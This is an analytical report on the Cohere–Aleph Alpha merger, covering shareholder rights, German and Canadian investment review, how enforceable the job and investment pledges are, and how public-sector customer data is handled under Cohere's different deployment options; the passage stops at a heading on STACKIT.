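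Gomez said in October 2025 that Cohere would go public "soon". The new money makes a listing less urgent, but it also brings in investors who will eventually want to sell. When a company lists, its preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, which ends most of the private vetoes attached to them, and anyone can then buy shares on the market. Rights that the articles give to a special German share could survive a listing, but only if the German government insisted on this from the start. The company would also have to publish a prospectus describing its major shareholders, share classes and important contracts, which may be the public's first chance to read the safeguards.

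### What becomes of the old vetoes

Schwarz and Bosch each received a veto on certain issues at Aleph Alpha when they invested in late 2023, according to a WirtschaftsWoche report cited by heise online. Schwarz's purchase of Bosch's shares still needed regulatory approval in early 2026. If the purchase has since been completed, Bosch no longer has a veto.

Schwarz's veto probably ends with the merger. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, a post on a private investor's blog, describes the deal as a share swap in which Aleph Alpha's owners exchange their shares for Cohere shares. Cohere then becomes Aleph Alpha's only shareholder and can rewrite its articles of association. Schwarz can no longer block decisions at Aleph Alpha's shareholder meetings because it no longer holds shares there.

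Schwarz was in a strong position to ask for replacement rights in Cohere. It had a veto at the company Cohere wanted to buy, it was offering €500 million, and it owned the data centres that the combined company planned to use. It would be surprising if it had settled for ordinary shares. But any new rights would protect Schwarz's interest in selling cloud services and earning a return, not Germany's digital sovereignty.

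### Two posts for Aleph Alpha's executives

With Scheer as chief operating officer and Weinbach as chief research officer, people from Aleph Alpha have influence over daily business. A chief operating officer typically has a say in which offices grow and which customers get attention. A chief research officer can steer projects and hiring towards Heidelberg. This influence may do more to protect a research centre at risk of slow decline than a veto that nobody has a reason to use.

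However, under Canadian corporate law the board appoints officers and can remove them, though it may owe them severance under their contracts. Officers have no vote on the board unless they are also directors, and they must act in the company's interests rather than Germany's. Nothing suggests that a successor has to come from Aleph Alpha or live in Germany.

Aleph Alpha's history shows that an executive or board post is a weak safeguard. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025 and, according to reports relayed by heise online, was not going to take the planned role of advisory board chair either. He was still the largest shareholder, with 28%, which by the estimate above would become a little over 2% of the combined company.

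### German foreign-investment review

Germany's legal power to review the merger is much older than the one-euro stake. Under the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (*Außenwirtschaftsgesetz*) and its ordinance, the economics ministry can review purchases of German companies by buyers from outside the EU and the four EFTA countries. This includes Cohere because it is Canadian, and friendly relations between Germany and Canada do not exempt it.

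Review starts at 10% of the votes for companies that run critical infrastructure and some of their suppliers, including certain cloud providers, at 20% for companies working with listed sensitive technologies, and at 25% for any other company. Cohere is buying all of Aleph Alpha, so the ministry can review the deal whichever category applies. The category only determines whether the companies must notify the ministry of the deal and wait for clearance.

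The list of sensitive technologies includes AI, but defines it narrowly. The product must be able to improve its own algorithms and be usable for automated cyberattacks, for imitating people to spread disinformation, or for certain kinds of surveillance. Lawyers could argue about whether Aleph Alpha's software for public offices meets this definition. They would probably have filed anyway, because the ministry can otherwise open a review up to five years after signing. Stricter rules apply to arms makers and some suppliers of security technology, even when the buyer is from the EU. Aleph Alpha's work for the German armed forces would not automatically bring it under those rules.

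The ministry has two months from learning of a contract to open a formal review. It then normally has four months from receiving the full documents to reach a decision, with extensions for difficult cases. It asks whether the purchase is likely to harm public order or security in Germany or another EU country. It can clear the deal, sign a contract with the buyer, issue orders or, with the federal cabinet's consent, prohibit it. In 2022 the cabinet used these powers to limit the Chinese shipping company Cosco to less than 25% of a Hamburg container terminal, instead of the 35% it had agreed to buy.

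It is not publicly known whether the ministry has reviewed Cohere's purchase. The phrase "regulatory approvals" is poor evidence of a review, because heise online used the same words about Schwarz's purchase of Bosch's shares, a deal between two German companies that most likely needed only competition clearance. The ministry does not normally publish its decisions on individual purchases, so it could have cleared the merger without the public knowing. A prohibition seems very unlikely, because the digital minister has presented the deal on stage.

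Conditions are more plausible. The spokesperson's phrase that the company "commits itself" would fit a contract from such a review or a shareholder agreement equally well. But the ministry can lawfully impose conditions only on security grounds, so it could demand continued supply to the armed forces or protection for sensitive know-how far more easily than jobs in Heidelberg. This may be one reason Germany also wanted a share.

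The review could matter more in a later sale, because the law also covers indirect purchases. An American company that bought the Toronto parent would also acquire Aleph Alpha, and Germany could review that part of the deal even if its special share were in the wrong company or had lapsed. The bidder might respond by selling Aleph Alpha to a German buyer and keeping everything in Toronto. Germany would then be left with whatever staff and technology were still in Heidelberg.

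### The Investment Canada Act

Canada's law differs in having an economic test as well as a security test. The economic test applies when a non-Canadian buys control of a Canadian business above a certain size. In 2025 the threshold was C$1.386 billion for most private buyers and C$2.079 billion for those from trade-agreement partners such as the United States and EU countries. The government adjusts these figures every year. The buyer must convince the minister that the purchase is likely to be of "net benefit" to Canada, judged by factors including its effects on employment, productivity and Canadian participation.

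A national-security review can cover an investment of any size, including a minority stake. The federal cabinet can block the investment, attach conditions or order the investor to sell.

| | German review | Investment Canada Act |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Non-EU and non-EFTA buyers, and all foreign buyers in defence | Non-Canadian buyers |
| Trigger | 10%, 20% or 25% of votes | Control above a set value, or a security concern at any size |
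| Test | Public order or security | Net benefit to Canada, and national security |
| Typical conditions | Continued supply, protected know-how, limits on the stake | Jobs, investment, Canadian management, security measures |
| Cohere buys Aleph Alpha | Covered | Not covered |
| An American company buys Cohere | Covered as far as Aleph Alpha is concerned | Covered |

To pass the economic test, buyers usually give the minister written promises, called undertakings, about things such as jobs, investment and the location of the head office. These are stronger than announcements because the minister can take the buyer to court for breaking them. US Steel gave undertakings on jobs and production when it bought the Canadian steelmaker Stelco in 2007, then shut down most of Stelco's operations in the financial crisis. Canada sued in 2009, and in a 2011 settlement US Steel agreed to keep producing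 in Canada until 2015 and to invest another C$50 million. Even enforceable promises have limits when the business is failing, and US Steel's Canadian subsidiary sought protection from creditors in 2014.

The act doesn't provide this protection in the present merger. Foreign buyers give undertakings in return for permission to take over a Canadian business, but Cohere is a Canadian company buying a German one. The merger didn't need Canada's permission under the act, so the government couldn't use the act to ask for undertakings. Aleph Alpha's shareholders do receive part of a Canadian company, but their stake of about 8%, spread over several owners, is far too small for control. Canada's commitments from October therefore rest on its investment contract, which the government can enforce like any other party to a contract.

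A German special share in the Canadian parent would give a foreign state powers over a Canadian business, so the national-security provisions of the Investment Canada Act could apply even if the share cost only one euro. Canada is unlikely to object to a partner it has worked with throughout, but it has reason to want to know exactly what Germany could veto.

If a foreign company tried to buy Cohere itself, the act would apply in full. At C$35.7 billion, Cohere is far above the economic threshold, and the minister could demand new undertakings from the buyer. Canada therefore has strong powers over an American takeover even without special shareholder rights. Its powers under the act are much weaker if Cohere stays Canadian but moves research abroad, licenses out its models or loses its staff. Germany's law has the same gap, and special rights would add the most in these cases.

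### Did Germany lose its AI company?

Critics say Germany has sold its main AI company and called the sale a partnership. *Aleph Alpha & Cohere* describes the deal as a "fire sale" of the original ambition to build an independent German champion. It bases this view on the share split and on Schwarz's new investment, which is going into Cohere rather than Aleph Alpha.

Mistral's example strengthens the critics' case. According to Riehl, the French AI company raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion (about C$33.7 billion), nearly as high as Cohere's. A European company could evidently reach this size without a buyer from another continent.

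Supporters reply that Aleph Alpha could no longer become a company like Mistral. It had stopped competing in large models two years earlier and was losing money, and Germany is now connected to a company that can afford to train them. Wildberger promised a "global AI champion". The critical blog post concedes that the alliance is better than Aleph Alpha disappearing, and that Schwarz may gain more influence over a relevant AI provider than it had over an isolated start-up.

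The critics are right about formal control. Aleph Alpha's largest German corporate investor now holds about a fifth of the company and has a veto. After the merger it would hold perhaps 4% of a much larger company, and its rights there are unknown.

They overstate what Germany gave up, though. Aleph Alpha was the best-known German AI company among public authorities, but Germany also has the defence company Helsing, the translation company DeepL and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Germany lost a home-grown rival to OpenAI when Aleph Alpha retreated from large models in 2024, while it still had German owners. With two or three years of cash left, Aleph Alpha might have found another buyer or survived as a smaller software business, but it had little prospect of developing frontier models again on its own.

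The supporters' claim about Schwarz is harder to assess. The group has influence as an investor and as a supplier of computing, and ignoring it would be expensive for Cohere. But Schwarz can sell its shares, and Cohere can rent computing elsewhere once its contracts allow. The combined company's larger size makes it more useful to Germany as a supplier, but also makes it more attractive to a foreign buyer and leaves German shareholders with a smaller share of the vote.

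## The pledges on investment, jobs and research

German shareholders will have few votes in the combined company, so the future of jobs and research in Heidelberg depends largely on what Cohere has promised and to whom. Cohere's promises to Canada are much more specific than those to Germany. Canada has published figures and dates for jobs and computing, while Germany has published neither.

Outsiders can check a pledge only if it has an amount, a deadline and a baseline (the starting figure to measure from). It also needs someone with the right to enforce it and a penalty for breaking it. In the table, "not stated" means the announcement omits the point, and "unpublished" means a contract may settle it but nobody has released the text.

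| Pledge | Amount | Deadline | Baseline | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in Toronto and Berlin | Two headquarters | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Heidelberg as a research centre | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Leadership roles in both countries | Two named executives from Aleph Alpha | Closing of the merger | Not stated | Unpublished | Unpublished |
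| More than 1,000 employees | Worldwide total | Closing of the merger | The two existing workforces | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Continued investment in both countries | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Jobs, research and investment in Germany (ministry's account) | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Probably the German government | Unpublished |
| New technical jobs in Canada | At least 1,000 | 2030 | Unpublished | Canadian government | Unpublished |
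| Additional computing in Canada | At least C$1.7 billion | 2030 | Unpublished | Canadian government | Unpublished |
| Canadian incorporation and headquarters | Not applicable | Not stated | Present position | Canadian government | Unpublished |
| Research and infrastructure spending in Canada | More than C$4 billion | 2031 | Counts from 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
| All new jobs in Canada | More than 1,500 | 2031 | Probably 2024 | Not stated | Not stated |
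| Paid student roles in Canada | More than 250 | 2029 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### The promises to both countries

In the September blog post by Cohere, the two headquarters and the Heidelberg research centre are only "plans".

The pledges would be easy to keep even if they were firm promises. "Headquarters" has no fixed legal meaning, so a Berlin office with little more than a sales team could be called one. A stricter definition would specify where the chief executive and finance chief work and where the board meets. Similarly, Heidelberg could be called a research centre with just ten researchers. The appointments of Scheer and Weinbach satisfy the pledge on leadership roles on the day the merger closes, whatever happens afterwards.

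The headcount doesn't protect jobs in either country, because it is a worldwide total. Cohere could close its Heidelberg office and still employ more than 1,000 people if it hired enough staff in Toronto.

Aleph Alpha's employees have some protection regardless of any pledge. When a buyer acquires a company's shares, the company remains the employer and its employment contracts continue. German law restricts dismissals, and a works council, if there is one, can usually negotiate compensation for large-scale redundancies. These rules make cutting jobs slower and more expensive, but they don't oblige Cohere to replace anyone who leaves.

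### What the German ministry says Cohere has accepted

The digital ministry's account goes further than the September announcement. According to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, the ministry's spokesperson said that the company commits to helping make Germany more competitive in AI and to "sichern" (secure) jobs, research and development, and investment there.

The German verb can mean preserving what exists or ensuring that something will exist. A promise to preserve jobs would naturally be measured against Aleph Alpha's workforce on an agreed date, but a promise to ensure that there are jobs may have no baseline. The promise to contribute to competitiveness is weaker still, since Cohere could hardly fail to make some contribution.

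The commitments are probably part of a binding text, though, and it may contain figures that the ministry chose not to release.

### What Canada got in writing

The Prime Minister of Canada listed Cohere's commitments when announcing the C$1.6 billion investment in October. Besides the jobs, computing and Canadian headquarters, they include three without figures: investing in research partnerships, creating openings for students and recent graduates, and continuing to work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body.

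The computing pledge is less generous than it looks. Cohere will "commit" at least C$1.7 billion by 2030, which could mean signing contracts by then and paying later. If the government invested its maximum of C$1.6 billion and all of it went into computing, Cohere would need only C$100 million from elsewhere to keep the pledge.

In a release that circulated in early November, Cohere gave the larger figures of C$4 billion and 1,500 jobs, but said only that it "expects to" reach them. The C$4 billion covers research and infrastructure from 2024 to 2031, so part of it is already spent. Trinh reports only the end date, so a reader could easily mistake the whole sum for new money. The computing project that Canada began subsidising in 2025 was worth C$725 million, and the release also lists a C$309 million deal for computing from Bell, the Canadian telecommunications company. If both count towards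 the C$4 billion and don't overlap, they make up about a quarter of it.

Research spending is largely salaries, so much of the remainder may be Cohere's ordinary payroll. Still, C$4 billion over eight years is an average of C$500 million a year, well above Cohere's reported annual recurring revenue in 2025. To spend that much, Cohere would have to grow quickly or use investors' money.

The job figures don't match either. The government expects at least 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030. Cohere's release says "at least 1,000" in its opening paragraph and "approximately 1,000" in its list of commitments, with 2031 as the deadline. It also describes an effort that started in 2024, so Cohere may be counting people it has already hired. The government's word "new" doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't specify a starting date.

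Canada's older computing subsidy has a different purpose. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's public record, *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, describes a C$240 million contribution under an agreement that runs from March 2025 to April 2049. The contribution is "partially conditionally repayable", which means Cohere must repay part of it if certain conditions are met. In such programmes, repayment often depends on the company's revenue.

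The expected result is that a data-centre provider will invest in Canada, with Cohere as its main customer. The record includes no job target and no penalty for leaving the country. The full agreement may contain both, since Canadian subsidy contracts commonly let the government stop payments or demand money back after a breach. If it does, Canada could have leverage over Cohere until 2049, long after the company's other published deadlines.

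### Schwarz's money is a different promise

The Schwarz Group's €500 million is an investor's promise to Cohere, made in an April release from Schwarz Digits, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside the pledges to Germany. The release does not oblige Cohere to spend any of the money in Germany. Cohere could use it to hire researchers in Toronto or rent computing in Texas.

Some of Schwarz's money will probably reach Germany anyway, because the combined company plans to use Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT. Cohere would then pay part of the money back to Schwarz and could describe those payments as investment in Germany. Preventing this would require a German investment target with rules on whether cloud bills count and whether money from German investors counts as Cohere's own.

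### Intentions, contracts and articles

The same promise can take several legal forms. Suppose Cohere promises to keep the research centre in Heidelberg open.

A pledge made in a press release is a statement of intent, and employees and ministries usually can't sue if the company drops it. Breaking the pledge may lose the company goodwill and government orders, which matter to a business that sells to the public sector, but the company can weigh that loss against the savings.

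A promise made in a contract with the German government is owed only to the government. The government can sue to enforce it, and the contract can set the payment for a breach in advance so that the government doesn't have to prove its loss. But the researchers normally can't enforce the contract, and the government can quietly agree to change it. If Cohere sold the Heidelberg business to another company, the promise would bind the buyer only if the contract required the buyer to accept it.

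A promise written into the articles of association stays in force when the shares change hands. Articles are good at controlling decisions, such as closing a site, but bad at securing results. Requiring consent to close the Heidelberg site is simple to apply, but a rule that the company must employ 200 researchers there would leave the directors in breach whenever resignations took the number below 200.

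The undertakings that buyers give in takeovers work much like contracts, except that they are enforced under a statute or a regulator's rules. Three earlier takeovers show how much the form of an undertaking matters.

### Kraft and Cadbury, 2010

Kraft, the American food company, approached the British chocolate maker Cadbury in September 2009. Cadbury was already planning to close its Somerdale factory near Bristol and move production to Poland. Kraft said it believed it could keep the factory open, and repeated this during the bid.

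The takeover took effect on 2 February 2010. A week later, Kraft announced that Somerdale would close after all, with the loss of about 400 jobs. It explained that Cadbury's move to Poland was too far advanced to reverse.

Kraft had not specified a number of jobs or a period, and it had given no enforceable undertaking. The Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, could examine only whether Kraft had taken enough care over its statement. In May 2010 it found that Kraft had honestly believed the statement but had no reasonable basis for it, because Kraft did not know the details of Cadbury's plan to close the factory. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft and its adviser Lazard but did not fine them, and the factory closed.

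The case led to stricter rules. Since 2011, a bidder in Britain has had to explain its plans for jobs and sites and keep to them for a year after the bid, unless it specifies another period. It can still keep its plans vague to avoid being held to them.

### SoftBank and Arm, 2016

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought the British chip designer Arm for about £24 billion in September 2016. By then, the Panel's rules also recognised "post-offer undertakings", which are binding promises that have precise terms and last for a set period. The Panel can ask a court to enforce them.

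SoftBank promised to at least double Arm's workforce in the UK within five years, increase it abroad, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge. The increases were measured from Arm's headcount at completion, which included about 1,700 people in the UK. SoftBank had to report its progress to the Panel. After the five years ended in September 2021, the Panel confirmed that SoftBank had complied.

SoftBank's jobs pledge for Arm is the best precedent for seeking numerical commitments from Cohere. But Arm was growing, and SoftBank might have hired many of these people without the pledge. The pledge also expired on schedule, and six months later, in March 2022, Arm announced that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide, with many of the losses in the UK.

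The undertakings did not protect British control of Arm either, since SoftBank already owned it. SoftBank could double the workforce in Cambridge and still sell the company without breaking its promises on jobs. The undertakings did not stop it from agreeing in 2020 to sell Arm to the American chip company Nvidia for US$40 billion. Opposition from competition authorities ended that sale in early 2022.

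### US Steel in Canada, 2007

US Steel gave the Canadian government 31 undertakings when it bought Stelco, and two of them later led to a court case. In those two, the company promised to raise production by at least 10% over three years and to keep an average of at least 3,105 full-time employees over the same period.

These clauses were good by most standards. They included numbers and an end date, and the government was entitled to sue. But when US Steel shut most of its Canadian operations during the financial crisis, it argued that the collapse in demand for steel was beyond its control.

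In its 2009 lawsuit, Canada asked the Federal Court to order US Steel to comply and to impose a penalty of C$10,000 a day for each broken undertaking. At that rate, each breach would cost C$3.65 million a year, probably less than running an idle blast furnace. US Steel challenged the penalty provisions as unconstitutional. It lost in the Federal Court in 2010 and on appeal in 2011, but the three years covered by the undertakings ran out during the litigation.

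The two sides settled in December 2011, and no court ever decided whether US Steel had an excuse. The settlement did not restore the original job target. US Steel permanently ended steelmaking in Hamilton in 2013 but continued it at Lake Erie, its other Canadian site.

An AI company faces a similar risk. If a competitor's models make Cohere's hard to sell, Cohere will want to cut research spending just when Germany and Canada most want it to keep its promises. A contract therefore has to specify whether a bad market excuses Cohere from those promises.

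### A Heidelberg pledge with numbers

Cohere's plan to "keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research center" could become a clause like the following. This illustration uses invented figures, and no published document contains such terms.

> From closing until 31 December 2031, Cohere shall employ at least 200 full-time-equivalent research staff in Heidelberg. Research staff are employees who spend at least 80% of their working time developing, testing or securing AI models. An independent auditor shall report the average of the four quarter-end figures to the German government each year, and the government may publish it. For each position by which the average falls below 200, Cohere shall pay the government €200,000 for that year. A fall in demand does not release Cohere from this duty. Any buyer of the Heidelberg business must accept the duty in writing.

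Negotiators would need to know how many researchers Aleph Alpha will have in Heidelberg at closing before they set the minimum. If it has 250, the clause's minimum of 200 allows Cohere to cut 50 of them. Measuring headcount as an annual average stops the company from meeting the minimum by hiring people in December and dismissing them in January.

The payment has to be higher than the cost of employing a researcher, or Cohere would save money by breaking the promise. Even at €200,000 per missing person per year, a shortfall of 50 people would cost only €10 million a year, which a company valued at more than US$20 billion can easily afford. The German government might also want the right to block a closure. The choice of law matters too, because German law generally accepts contractual penalties between businesses, while Canadian courts may refuse to enforce one they find oppressive.

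Cohere could still meet the headcount target while research in Heidelberg declines, for example by hiring junior staff to test models built in Toronto. A tougher clause would add a minimum computing budget or name the models that Heidelberg has to develop.

### Industrial policy or sovereignty?

Critics could object that these pledges have little to do with digital sovereignty, and that the term gives governments a convenient new reason to fund the well-paid jobs and successful companies they have always wanted.

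Statements from both governments strongly support this objection. Nichols (2026), in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*, reports that François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's finance minister, expects the state to play a larger role in creating domestic "champions". Heise reported that Solomon said "We take care of our champions" at the April announcement. In Germany, the ministry's spokesperson put competitiveness ahead of jobs and research.

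Adam Chambers, an opposition Conservative in Canada's parliament, made a related complaint. He told McIntyre that good terms should have attracted enough private money, and asked what gap the government was trying to fill. The government could answer that it was preserving control over an important supplier, since private investors have no reason to pay for that control. A thousand technical jobs would be a weaker answer, because a growing AI company would probably create many of them anyway.

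The reply to the critics is that a state can't run a system independently if nobody in the country understands it. Someone has to fix security holes, adapt the models to new laws and find out why they give wrong answers, which takes experience with the particular software. Gomez made a narrower version of this argument when he told heise that Aleph Alpha knew more than Cohere about small language models and European languages. Small models can run on modest hardware, which makes it easier for a public authority to operate them itself.

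This reply justifies keeping some jobs, but not a particular number of them. A few dozen engineers who can rebuild and repair the whole system would do more for German sovereignty than several hundred people in sales and customer support. The engineers would also need the source code, the model weights (the numbers produced by training that the model runs on) and permission to use them. As Cohere employees, they would have to stop work on a German system if Cohere told them to.

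Germany could close this gap by having an independent custodian hold a current copy of the code and weights and release it if Cohere stopped supporting the system. The government would then need a licence to use them and the right to hire the engineers. It could test the arrangement once a year by asking the Heidelberg team to build, install and repair a working version without help from Toronto.

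## How customers' data are handled

The promise to keep researchers in Heidelberg does not protect data that a public authority enters into one of Cohere's models, and the governance safeguards probably don't either. In *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, the digital ministry's spokesperson said Germany's guarantees covered competitiveness, jobs, research and investment, but did not mention customers' data. The phrase in Cohere's September press release comes without any terms. The unpublished texts could contain a clause on data, but they would be an odd place for one, since a shareholder's special rights concern the company's decisions rather than the running of a service.

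The product's design determines how much customer data Cohere can see, and the customer's contract limits what Cohere may do with it. Cohere's privacy policy does not cover enterprise customers' inputs and outputs. It refers these customers to their own agreement and, where there is one, to a data-processing addendum. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires a data-processing contract whenever one organisation processes personal data for another.

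### One benefit application, five routes

Suppose a welfare office in Kassel sends an application for disability benefits, including a doctor's report, to a model for a summary. Encryption can protect the text in transit and on disk. On ordinary hardware, however, the text must be readable in the machine's memory while the model processes it, so whoever runs the machine could in principle read it.

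Cohere offers five ways of running its models, one of them in two versions. The table follows the application through each. "Probably" marks an inference.

| Route | Where the model processes the application | Who holds the keys | What the logs contain | Use for training | Who can cut off service or updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Probably on Google Cloud in the US | Probably Cohere and Google | Application and summary for 30 days, plus usage data | Yes, unless the office opts out | Cohere, and Google as its supplier |
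| Model Vault, standard | US, EU or Canada | Probably Cohere and its cloud provider | Usage figures, but no text by default | Probably not, as Cohere keeps no text | Cohere and its cloud provider |
| Model Vault, encrypted | US only so far | Nobody outside the protected hardware | Model name, timing and data volume | No | Cohere and its cloud provider |
| Private cloud account | The office's chosen cloud | The office, the cloud provider or both | Whatever the office and the provider set up; Cohere may get usage data | Not by Cohere | The cloud provider (service), Cohere (updates) |
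| Own servers | The office's data centre | The office | Whatever the office sets up; Cohere may get usage data | Not by Cohere | Cohere (updates) |
| Air-gapped deployment | The office's data centre, with no outside connection | The office | Whatever the office sets up | Not by Cohere | Cohere (updates) |

### Cohere's hosted service

The hosted service is the easiest to start using and gives the application the least protection. According to the December 2025 version of Cohere's *Enterprise Data Commitments*, the company logs both the application and the summary and automatically deletes them after 30 days. Cohere may keep them longer if a law or the customer's contract requires it, or if it suspects misuse. When it suspects misuse, its safety and security staff may also read them. The misuse exception could matter to a welfare office, because an automatic filter might flag a doctor's report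 about an overdose or an assault.

Cohere can also use the text to train its models unless the customer turns this off in the settings. Opting out applies only to later data, so the office would have to do it before uploading anything. Cohere strips common types of personal information from text before using it for training, but a rare diagnosis in a small town can identify someone even when the name is removed. The commitments cover only paying customers, so a clerk who tries the service with a free trial key falls under Cohere's general terms instead.

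An enterprise customer can ask Cohere not to log any text. Cohere agrees only if the customer makes additional commitments about how it will use the service, because without logs the company can't monitor misuse in the same way. Cohere still collects usage data, such as how often the customer uses the service and which features it opens.

The commitments do not specify who holds the encryption keys. Cohere's staff can read logged text, so Cohere must be able to decrypt it or have a subcontractor do so.

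In its online trust centre, Cohere lists Google Cloud, located in the United States, as its infrastructure provider. Its listed subcontractors also include Fullstory, an American company whose software records how people use websites. *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* describes Cohere's technology as designed to work independently of the large US data-centre operators. The models can run without these operators, but Cohere's hosted service relies on Google.

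German social law lets welfare offices like Kassel's have such data processed only in the EU, in a few closely associated countries, or in places whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate. Canadian businesses have had this recognition since 2001. In 2023 the Commission extended it to American companies that join a certification scheme, so the Kassel office would have to check each American subcontractor separately.

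Cohere has probably revised these terms since December 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a new version in early September 2026. Its summary lists the 30-day deletion rule and the training opt-out as additions, but both were already in the December text, so the revision may have changed little. An authority would still need the addendum, which Cohere sends to hosted-service customers on request.

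### Model Vault

Model Vault gives each customer a separate installation that Cohere runs. According to Cohere's *Model Vault Overview*, customers can host it in the United States, the EU or Canada, and Cohere keeps no prompts or responses by default. Model Vault also runs open models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen. The Kassel office could therefore stop using Cohere's models and still depend on Cohere to run the system.

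"Dedicated" means slightly less than it appears to. According to Cohere's *Standard Vault Overview*, the isolation is logical, meaning that software keeps customers apart while they share authentication and the underlying computing nodes, processors and memory. This is normal in cloud computing, but the application is readable in that memory while the model summarises it.

The overview does not name the cloud company that hosts each region. Google is the obvious candidate because it already provides infrastructure for Cohere. If Google hosts the EU region, a vault there would keep the application in Europe, but on an American company's machines.

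The encrypted version addresses the problem of readable memory with a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot look into. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* describes how a request travels:

1. Software at the welfare office asks the vault to prove which hardware and code it is running. This check is called remote attestation.
2. If the proof matches the approved values, the software encrypts the application with a public key. Only the protected hardware has the matching private key. If the proof fails, the software sends nothing.
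3. Cohere's network passes the encrypted application on. It can read routing information, such as the name of the model, but not the text.
4. The protected hardware decrypts the application, the model writes the summary, and the hardware encrypts the summary for the return journey.

Cohere cannot train on text it cannot read, nor could it give a court a readable copy if one demanded it. This is a much stronger assurance than a promise not to read the text.

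The proof shows only that the vault is running approved code, which could still be harmful. Every update changes the values that the office's software checks for, and Cohere's build process registers the new ones. An office that didn't want to trust Cohere on this would have to examine the code, rebuild it and compare the result, which few public authorities could do.

The quality of the evidence also depends on the chip. Cohere's *Compliance* explains that on Intel hardware, an Intel service signs the record of the check, so an auditor can verify it later. On AMD hardware, a program on the customer's side signs the record with a temporary key, and a third party cannot verify it later. A welfare office that expects questions from a data-protection authority should therefore ask for Intel hardware.

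In *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, Cohere acknowledges several remaining risks. Attackers might infer information from tiny differences in the hardware's behaviour or gain deep physical access to the machine, and outsiders can still see when the office sends requests and how large they are. Encryption keeps the application secret, but the operator can still interrupt the service by stopping or restarting the environment.

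The encrypted version is in beta and available only in the United States, with the EU and Canada "coming soon". For now, a German authority must either keep the application in the EU without protection in memory or send it to the United States to get that protection.

### Private cloud, own servers and air gap

With the remaining deployment options, Cohere does not process customers' data. According to Knauth's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), customers can run Cohere's technology in private clouds, on their own infrastructure or in fully isolated environments. Cohere states in its data commitments that it receives no prompts or outputs from private deployments or from its models on other companies' cloud platforms.

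In a private cloud account, the office rents machines from a cloud provider and runs the model there in its own closed-off network. A simpler option is to use Cohere's models through the provider's own AI service, for example on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. Cohere's privacy policy describes the data as staying in the environment of the customer "or the third-party cloud provider". This arrangement protects the application from Cohere but not from the provider. The office can manage its own encryption keys, but on ordinary machines the provider's hardware must still hold readable text while the model runs. The provider's terms also determine what it logs and when it may suspend the account.

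An office that runs a model on its own servers controls the machines, keys and logs, and decides when to install updates. Cohere designed Command A, a language model it released in 2025, to run on only two data-centre graphics chips. These cost tens of thousands of euros each, which a state's computing centre can afford more easily than a single town can.

Cohere's terms allow it to receive some usage data from private deployments if the commercial agreement provides for this. The data can include how long people use the system, which features they open and how much text they enter in total, but not the text itself. An authority can refuse this in its contract, and probably should in sensitive fields, where a sudden jump in use can be revealing.

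Customers' data could also reach Cohere through technical support, because an engineer who connects remotely to fix a fault may see the application on the screen. Cohere tells customers that private deployments need no data-processing addendum because it receives no prompts or outputs. That claim is too broad if its engineers ever get remote access, because German data-protection authorities generally treat maintenance as data processing when the engineer could see personal data. German public authorities usually buy software on standard public-sector terms (EVB-IT), which include a warranty against hidden functions that send data out.

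An air-gapped deployment cuts off usage data and remote support. Staff check updates and carry them in on a physical medium, and engineers have to come to the building. Cohere cannot switch anything off from Toronto. Security fixes arrive more slowly, and the office's own staff have more work and could also misuse the data. This would be excessive for one benefit application, but an authority handling classified material might have no other choice.

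These routes differ a great deal in sovereignty by Cohere's standard. Cohere's *Sovereign AI in Germany*, published on 4 December 2026, cites a study it commissioned from the market researcher IDC. The study defines sovereign AI as an organisation's freedom to choose and control how its systems are developed, run and maintained, including the technologies they depend on. The hosted service gives a customer little of that freedom. Self-hosting lets a customer control how the model is run, but not how Cohere develops it.

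### Aleph Alpha's products

Aleph Alpha mainly sells software for customers to run themselves. Its PhariaAI suite combines language models with tools for building assistants and searching documents, and customers can install it in their own data centre or in a cloud. If the Kassel office ran it in-house, the application would stay in the building, the office would hold the encryption keys and decide what was logged, and Aleph Alpha would have no text to train on. Aleph Alpha could stop supplying updates but would have no direct control over the running system. If the office used a cloud, the cloud operator would have the same access as with Cohere's models. If Aleph Alpha ran the software for the office, data handling would depend on the contract, including its list of subcontractors.

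Aleph Alpha's services can expose more data than its software does. Deutscher reports that the company's engineers build custom tests to check that the models work as expected, and help customers put the models into operation. A test for summarising benefit applications, for example, needs sample applications, and the engineers will read real ones unless the benefits office invents or anonymises the samples.

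The merger does not automatically change existing contracts. In a share swap, the Heidelberg company remains the customers' contracting party, and its data terms stay in force until it and the customer agree to change them. Under the GDPR, Aleph Alpha would need customers' authorisation before Cohere's staff in Toronto could process their data. Many contracts authorise subcontractors in general in advance, but Aleph Alpha must then tell customers about each new one and give them a chance to object. Authorities that do not want their data processed in Toronto should therefore read these notices carefully after the merger closes.

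It is less clear which products will continue. In early October, the financial news service dpa-AFX reported the release of Kolibri, Aleph Alpha's model for public administration. Kolibri has good prospects, because Aleph Alpha released it only weeks after signing the merger agreement and because it fits the expertise in small models and European languages for which Gomez praised the company. PhariaAI is more at risk because it overlaps with North, Cohere's workplace platform, and a company with two similar products usually ends up developing only one. But Schwarz has a reason to resist a quick shutdown, since The Logic reports that it has already introduced Aleph Alpha's tools across its operations.

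A customer moving from PhariaAI to North would have to transfer its documents, user permissions and test results, and rebuild some of its custom applications. If it also moved from its own servers to a service run by Cohere, its data flow would change completely, even though the supplier might call the move an upgrade.

### STACKIT

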